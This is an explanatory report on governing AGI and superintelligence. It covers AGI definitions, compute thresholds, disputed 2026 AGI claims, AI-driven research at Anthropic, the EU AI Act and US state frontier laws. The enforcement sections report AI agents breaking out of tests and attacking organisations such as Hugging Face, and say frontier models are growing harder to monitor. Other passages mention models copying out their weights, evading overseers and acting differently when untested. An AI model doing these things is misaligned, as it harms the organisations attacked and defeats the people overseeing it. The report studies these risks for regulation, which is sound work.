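# Governing AGI: what is regulated, who regulates it and how, before and after superintelligence

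## The three questions of AI governance and the two phases

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with systems that people can still test, understand and switch off. A newer part deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed them in virtually every domain. People disagree about whether these systems are some years away or already here. Rules for present systems may not carry over to them, because nearly all of these rules rely at some point on a person who can check what a system did. The current phase is the period in which that check still works. The post-AGI phase begins once general systems match people, and the difference between the phases is greatest once superintelligent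 systems exist.

Every rule about AI has an object, an authority and an instrument, whether a parliament passed it or a company wrote it for itself. The object is what the rule applies to. The authority sets, checks or enforces the rule. The instrument is how the rule regulates the object, and can range from a mild duty to publish something to a ban.

| Question | Option | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
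| Object | Use | A bank scores loan applicants by computer |
| | Model | A seller must document a model before others build on it |
| | Developer | A company that trains the largest models must publish a safety plan |
| | Computing power | A company must report any training run above a set size |
| | Capability | Extra security applies to any model that can help design a pathogen |
| | Agent | A spending limit applies to an assistant that can buy things by itself |
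| Authority | Company | Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets its own risk thresholds |
| | US state | California legislates for developers of the most capable models |
| | National agency | The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft |
| | Regional body | The European Commission enforces parts of EU law on AI |
| | International organisation | The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites |
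| Instrument | Disclosure | A company publishes its test results |
| | Audit | An outside accountant examines a company's books |
| | Licence | A drug maker needs approval before it sells a drug |
| | Fine | A data-protection authority penalises a firm that leaked records |
| | Emergency order | A regulator grounds an aircraft type after a crash |
| | Prohibition | San Francisco bans police use of facial recognition |
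| | Inspection | Inspectors enter a chemical plant and count the stock |

The answers to the three questions can vary independently. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition targets a use of the software, the regulator is a city, and the method is prohibition. The ban covers only use by city agencies, so it doesn't apply to a shop owner who runs the same software on customers. If the city had banned the software itself, the ban would also cover the shop and any phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face.

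The term a legislature chooses for what it regulates therefore matters a great deal. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It notes that the definition in a statute determines both the scope of the law and the powers of the agency that enforces it. Courts in many countries also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what engineers had in mind. A bad choice of term leads to what the review calls "governance misspecification", in which legislators use a term as a proxy for their real goal and the technology then changes until the term no longer matches that goal.

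### Kinds of system

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a few. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow even though it outperforms people at that task. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Models stop being frontier models as better ones appear, so legislators often define the class by the amount of computation used to train them.

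There is no agreed definition of AGI. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, by Musser, describes how the term began in technical papers and has since shifted in meaning. One careful definition, in *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), is a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, for example tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Many people use "superintelligence" for something weaker, a system that outperforms any individual human. Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level on all tasks between AGI and ASI.

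Both definitions lean on a theoretical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the paper's authors. It takes every task that a computer could pose, scores an agent on each, and averages the scores with more weight on simple tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V is the reward the agent can expect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the task. The sum runs over all tasks. The result is a continuum with no threshold for AGI or superintelligence, and a regulator could not calculate it because no general procedure exists for finding K. Genewein and colleagues use the measure to ground their rough definitions and do not offer it as a test.

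They also point out that "human level" rises as people get better tools and education, a problem any legal definition would inherit. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. To rule this out, they give their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. A statute could also fix a date, but somebody would then have to estimate what ten thousand specialists without modern software would have achieved.

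### Scoping a rule for AGI

A legislature that still wants a law on AGI has to decide what the law should cover. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Schuett (2019) considers this question for ordinary AI, using the requirements that courts in the European Union and the United States set for legal definitions. A definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information at hand, and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Schuett finds that existing definitions of "AI" fail the most important of these requirements because they include harmless game-playing programs and rely on a notion of intelligence that nobody can define precisely. He recommends dropping the term and defining the sources of risk instead: how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do.

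Rules for today's AI systems are often best scoped by use, since lawyers know how to define a use such as "facial recognition for law enforcement". This works less well for AGI because its defining trait is generality, so a list of its uses would have no natural end. Schuett judges it "less fruitful" to define specific applications for AGI, though he leaves room for distinguishing broad types, such as systems that only answer questions and systems that carry out commands. Scoping rules by technical method is also difficult, because researchers disagree about which methods could produce AGI. The remaining option is to scope them by capability. Schuett doubts that anyone can define generality itself without hopeless vagueness, so he proposes naming capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own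 performance".

The move from uses to capabilities seems right to methodical critics of AI law for the reason he gives, but the example is weaker than the argument. Read literally, his definition covers a chess program that improves by playing against itself, yet game-playing programs are his own usual example of systems that need no regulation. He partly answers this by recommending that a definition combine several elements. For example, a law could cover only general-purpose models that improve themselves and exceed a certain size.

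### Counting training compute

Size is where most legislators have in fact gone, and they measure it by training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. For the usual kind of language model a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and each intermediate result, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.

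Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost ten times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and 4% below the 10^26 threshold in American laws on frontier developers. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model above the American threshold.

The formula appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate the result before training starts, which nobody can do for a model's capabilities. For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, only those active parameters count. The formula also leaves out any computation the developer later uses for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), unless someone adds it separately.

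Compute thresholds also become outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became steadily less effective. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, a rate at which they would go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. Better algorithms weaken a threshold further because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

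### Whether AGI has arrived

No date or test separates the two phases, so legislators cannot write one into law and wait for it. Events in the autumn of 2026 showed that nobody is close to having one.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but the company did not formally declare that it had built AGI, as *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

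Their best evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. OpenAI claimed that Astra saturates it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize added that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed the label within days.

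A statute probably could not have settled this. The same model's scores in the two runs differed by 37 percentage points because of the software around it. A legal threshold of 90% would have given opposite results on the same day, so drafters would also have to specify that software, which a developer could change a week later.

The argument has continued since then and is no closer to being settled. In October Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still expected AGI to arrive in the future, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). As recently as December 2025, he had said it was five to ten years away. Earlier in 2026 he had named continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as missing pieces. He has also admitted that he uses some of his urgent language to get governments' attention, so his dates may not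 be pure forecasts.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. Elon Musk declared in a post that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that the post identified no model and offered no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that it was a strange superintelligence that still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours.

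LeCun's objection has force against Musk, because if superintelligence means superiority at virtually everything people do, one large exception counts against it. The objection has much less force against the claim that AGI is here, because a system can match people on most cognitive tasks and still drive badly. The two men were arguing about superintelligence, and they left open whether AGI is here.

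The proof itself may matter more for governance than the quarrel about it. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the formal version runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the classical result within a day. Yet the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human fully understands the proof. People could therefore test the result but not yet follow it. In the current phase, institutions are supposed to be able to test, understand and switch off AI systems, but there is no reason to expect them to lose these abilities all at once. Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, because hardly any other work that governments care about can be checked mechanically.

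### AI research by AI

A less dramatic sign of transition is the share of AI research done by AI systems. The worry is a feedback loop in which better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate. If each improvement also raises that rate, growth becomes hyperbolic and in theory reaches infinity on a finite date. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction in finite systems usually slows growth into an S-curve well before then. Nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

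In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" still meant work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, so the trend is more informative than the level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* pairs this measure with measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power.

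On 5 November METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reported the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate is weak evidence, because it comes from informal polls and interviews and the overall pace of progress only roughly doubled. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, although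 METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon grow.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material allowed several plausible readings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given competitors a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason, but the redactions prevent any third party from checking the conclusion.

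Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, commenting that, on her reading, Anthropic had already passed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

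In this episode, the object of governance was a set of internal models that no customer had used, so a rule that applies only from public release would not have covered them. Anthropic was the authority because it wrote the thresholds, invited the reviewer and decided what the public could read. The instrument was a voluntary outside review. Schuett's capability emerged gradually, so a law that depended on a yes-or-no answer to whether Claude can improve itself would have been hard to apply. In November, neither answer would have been good, because people were in charge but the models were doing more of the work each month.

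### Prevent, manage or govern within

Nobody can say when the second phase will begin, so proposals for dealing with it differ first in whether they would take effect before or after it starts.

Some people want to prohibit superintelligence, or stop developers well short of it, because they think no one knows how to control such a system and a mistake could be permanent. A prohibition has to take effect before superintelligence exists, so it has to apply to something that comes earlier, such as a large training run or the automation of AI research. It will therefore also prohibit some harmless work, and how much depends on where the threshold is set.

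Others expect the second phase, or think it worth having, and want to manage the entry, including its pace and who gets there first. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, The Indian Express reports, while Huang and President Trump disagreed. This approach needs ongoing measurement of progress that does not depend on the companies' goodwill, and an authority that can act on worrying results. The METR review provided a little of this measurement but no power to act on it.

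A smaller body of work addresses how to govern in the second phase, assuming that superintelligent systems exist and people must live alongside them. The usual instruments, such as audits and inspections, may not work in this phase because they require an inspector who can follow what is going on. Genewein and colleagues consider defining a superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. If that held for checking AI systems, a human reviewer would not improve the results. They do not use the definition themselves, partly because getting results that people value from such a system would still require people.

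## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run until August 2028. The European Commission, the Union's executive body, proposed it in 2021 as a product-safety law, like those for toys and lifts. Under this approach, anyone who sells a system for a risky purpose must first show that it is safe enough. This works for narrow AI because officials can check a narrow system's purpose against a list. General-purpose models have no single purpose that can be checked this way, so legislators added separate rules for them during the negotiations. The Act now regulates both uses and models, through different authorities and from different dates.

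Two imaginary products illustrate the difference. The first is a hiring tool that a small software company in Lisbon sells to employers for ranking job applicants. The tool runs on the second product, a language model that the company rents from an American developer. Training the model took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Uses: the hiring tool

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few outright, including inferring people's emotions in the workplace. The Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, so the Lisbon company may not offer a feature that scores how enthusiastic a candidate looks on video.

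AI that ranks job applicants is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Annex III lists recruitment alongside areas such as credit scoring and policing, where a faulty system can do someone lasting harm. Before it sells the tool, the company must set up a process for managing risks, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and design the tool so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The employer must then put competent people in charge of that oversight. Some employers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the tool. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

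Limited-risk uses carry only transparency duties. If the tool interviews candidates through a chatbot, the chatbot must identify itself as automated. Deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content needs a machine-readable mark. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a company that ignores these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

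In December 2026 the high-risk duties, which make up most of this regime, did not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's proposal of November 2025 to delay the duties until standards and testing bodies were in place. The amending law that followed, the AI Omnibus, delayed the duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, including those that protect job applicants. For high-risk systems inside regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

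The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Before that, the Commission had relied on other laws, such as the Digital Services Act, under which it opened an investigation of X in January 2026 after such images from the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the two products |
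|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses | The hiring tool may not read candidates' emotions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | The developer must comply, but the Commission cannot yet fine it |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and the Commission's enforcement powers | The tool's chatbot must identify itself; the developer can face fines |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for models on the market before August 2025 | The developer's older models must comply too |
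| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties | The Lisbon company must meet the full list before it sells the tool |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | None |

Rules on uses should survive a change of technology fairly well, since the Lisbon company would still be ranking applicants if it swapped its model for a far more capable one. The duty of human oversight is more fragile. If the model assessed candidates in ways that no personnel officer could follow, the officer could still overrule it but would have little basis for deciding when to do so.

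### Models: the 10^25 threshold

The language model is subject to the rules on general-purpose models. The Act defines these by their "significant generality", which is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. One exception is a model that can only transcribe speech, which is too narrow to qualify even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

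Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Lisbon company needs the documentation because it can hardly explain its own tool without knowing something about the underlying model. If the developer withholds it, the company can complain to the European Commission through the channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

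"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The example model would pass that figure about a tenth of the way through its training. Its developer must notify the Commission sooner, within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before a large training run begins.

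The total includes more than the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for failed experiments does not count. Neither does the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (distillation), so a developer could distil a very capable model and stay under the threshold. Estimates may also be off by 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

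The presumption can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the Act has a remedy for each error. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the developer bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It may not argue that its safeguards have made the model harmless. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission would have to use this power to cover the distilled model, and could do so only if someone noticed the model first.

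The law compares a model's capabilities with the current frontier, so the Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level. This keeps the class from expanding as compute grows, but a model does not become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one. A company that trains a model in 2029 as capable as the best of 2026 could argue that the model no longer belongs in the class, even though it could help with the same cyberattacks.

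The Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is quicker than amending the Act. It kept the figure when it published its guidelines in July 2025 and promised to keep looking for other measures of capability. American laws on frontier developers use 10^26, so the EU's presumption covers more models.

### Who enforces which part

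Different authorities supervise the hiring tool and the language model, even though the tool runs on the model. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. A Portuguese authority would supervise the hiring tool, because national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems. If the American developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

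This division is sensible because few of the 27 member states could test a frontier model, and an office in Brussels is badly placed to check how a hospital in Porto recruits nurses. The Lisbon company changes the model when it fine-tunes it on old job applications, which could have made it unclear whether the company counts as the model's provider. To settle this, the Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than a small company could afford.

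The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It can advise the AI Office and alert it about particular models, but it cannot give developers orders.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for the developer of a model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including through tests that try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack. The guidelines treat the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, including when the model copies itself out. The developer must assess risks over the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view starts with the large training run.

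The Code of Practice for general-purpose models spells out these short, general duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to always assess four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Signatories promise to continue with a model's development or use only if they find the risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on each model.

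Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have fairly strong reasons to do so. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties and explain how its own methods achieve this, and it can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in return for commitments they have carried out.

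### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the rules for AI models, the European Commission could not fine anyone, and its AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as still the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve.

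Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models for testing. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

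The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety, covering how developers secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate them and how the developers monitor them after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the informal talks. According to *KI-Angriffe*, a German-language agency report from October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and mentioned several Chinese companies.

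The legal force of the requests is less clear than most of the coverage suggests. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and the German report also calls them binding. Yet Mätzler, whose company represents model developers in the EU, gives their title as "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, though a false answer can lead to a fine. The Act is stricter for models, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request as well as for giving misleading answers. The title probably reflects a polite first approach, and a developer would be unwise to read it as permission not to answer.

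In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Both companies had disclosed such incidents over the summer. The most prominent was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

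On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after the powers took effect, neither company had faced a formal decision.

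### A model that never leaves its developer

Suppose the American developer doesn't sell its model but uses it to research the next one. Something close to this is already common. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's spring 2026 estimate that internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones.

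The Act places its duties for models on a "provider", and a developer becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. If the developer plans to release the model eventually, notification can come before training, and the risk assessment covers the training run from its start. If it has no such plan, the same run may carry no duties at all. Whether the duties apply therefore depends largely on the developer's intention, which it can change or leave open.

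Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble to the Act, only partly solves the problem. It exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but it excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the view that models with systemic risk cannot use the exemption for internal processes. This interpretation leaves the research exclusion in place.

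Pistillo argues that the Act could still cover most internal use. It applies to any AI system that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A research department can do little with a model until engineers connect it to tools, code and computing power, which together with the model form an AI system. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system and puts the system into service. The duties would then begin on the day the developer's staff start work with the system, and the Act would not cover training and testing before that day.

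A developer could reply in several ways, most obviously by arguing that improving AI is research and so falls under Article 2(6), which exempts AI that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo answers with an analogy from the EU's law on chemicals, which gives special treatment to laboratory work on less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats work on new products separately. By that standard, researchers who train a small model to deceive people so that they can study deception are doing science, while those who use their best model to speed up work on the next commercial one are developing a product. The distinction is sensible, but the AI Act does not define either kind of research, and a court could draw the line elsewhere.

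Another reply is that the argument for bringing the most capable models under the Act relies on Recital 97, which is part of the preamble. Article 2 covers those who place general-purpose models on the market and does not mention putting such models into service. EU courts let a recital clarify an article but not override it, a principle Pistillo himself uses to reject a broad reading of a different recital. He can answer that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, which is permissible. Even so, a recital is a weak basis for the argument.

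Even Pistillo's reading might not cover a model kept outside Europe. A developer that ran the model only in California, gave no European staff access to it and sent none of its output to Europe would have a good case that nothing had happened "in the Union". This would be inconvenient but possible for most large developers, which have European offices.

The Code's treatment of loss of control fills some of this gap. The safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used that model to develop other models, and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. This is the right information to request about an internal model. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act's scope.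 It lets the AI Office see internal work on models that are on the market or headed there. If a company never releases a model, the office depends on that company's willingness to apply the Code anyway, and Meta has not signed it.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the agent incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. If it opens proceedings on that basis and a company contests them, the Court of Justice may have to decide what the Act covers. California's legislators avoided this uncertainty by naming internal use in their law.

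### Too heavy, or too weakly enforced

Industry's main complaint is that the rules are too burdensome. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

The complaint about cost is not very persuasive for frontier models. The heavier duties fall on the few companies that can pay for a training run above 10^25 FLOP, and most of them accepted the safety chapter voluntarily. The Commission has also kept the entry test simple, with one number, a generous margin of error and an exemption for ordinary fine-tuning. Kaplan's point about uncertainty is more persuasive, because a developer cannot tell from the Act whether an internal model is covered. But that is an argument for a clearer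 law, which could well be stricter.

The Lisbon company has a better case. Without finished standards, it would have had to prove that its tool met requirements nobody had yet put into technical terms, and it has no legal department to handle the risk. Legislators largely accepted this argument when they passed the delay. Job applicants, who had no comparable lobby, bear the burden of that decision.

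Critics on the other side doubt that the Commission can enforce the rules it already has. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The advocacy group Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and, as Lawfare notes, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

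The Commission can reply that quiet contact with companies gets it information. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It also made its first formal requests within weeks of gaining its new powers, and four months is a short time to build a case that would survive an appeal. These points are fair, but the companies may have been forthcoming because they expected the Commission to use its formal powers, and that expectation will fade if it never does.

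A harder problem is that the Act relies on what developers declare. They estimate their own compute, test their own models and decide what counts as a reportable incident. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls for the capacity to verify such claims, particularly those about compute and test results. Compute is easier to verify because it leaves traces in electricity bills and chip purchases. To verify test results, the AI Office must run its own tests and have grounds for believing that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. More staff would help with the tests, but it is an open research question whether anyone can establish such grounds for a model more capable than its examiners, and the Act has no fallback if nobody can.

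## Laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois, and the federal FRONTIER Act

The EU's AI Act may not cover a company that keeps a model to itself. California, New York and Illinois regulate the developer, so their laws can apply once it has begun a very large training run, whether or not it ever sells the model. The states can therefore act earlier, and they can ask about things that no test of a model would reveal, such as who guards its weights (its trained parameters) and whether staff may report a danger.

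California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congress is considering a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, which in its original form would displace much of all three.

### What the states require

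SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most duties fall on the large developers. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it protects the models' weights. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evades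 control.

The developer must then do what it promised in its framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company therefore writes much of the rule it has to obey. Lawmakers did not have to guess which safety techniques would matter in 2028, which is an advantage in a field that changes this fast. But SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer that promises little is hard to fault.

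SB 53 goes furthest beyond the European rules in its treatment of internal use. The framework must cover the risks of models that only the developer's own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A large developer must send a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another agreed schedule, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires.

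SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report internally. The protection doesn't cover an engineer on another team who notices such a danger.

New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53. The two laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and both rely on frameworks that developers publish. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. RAISE has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

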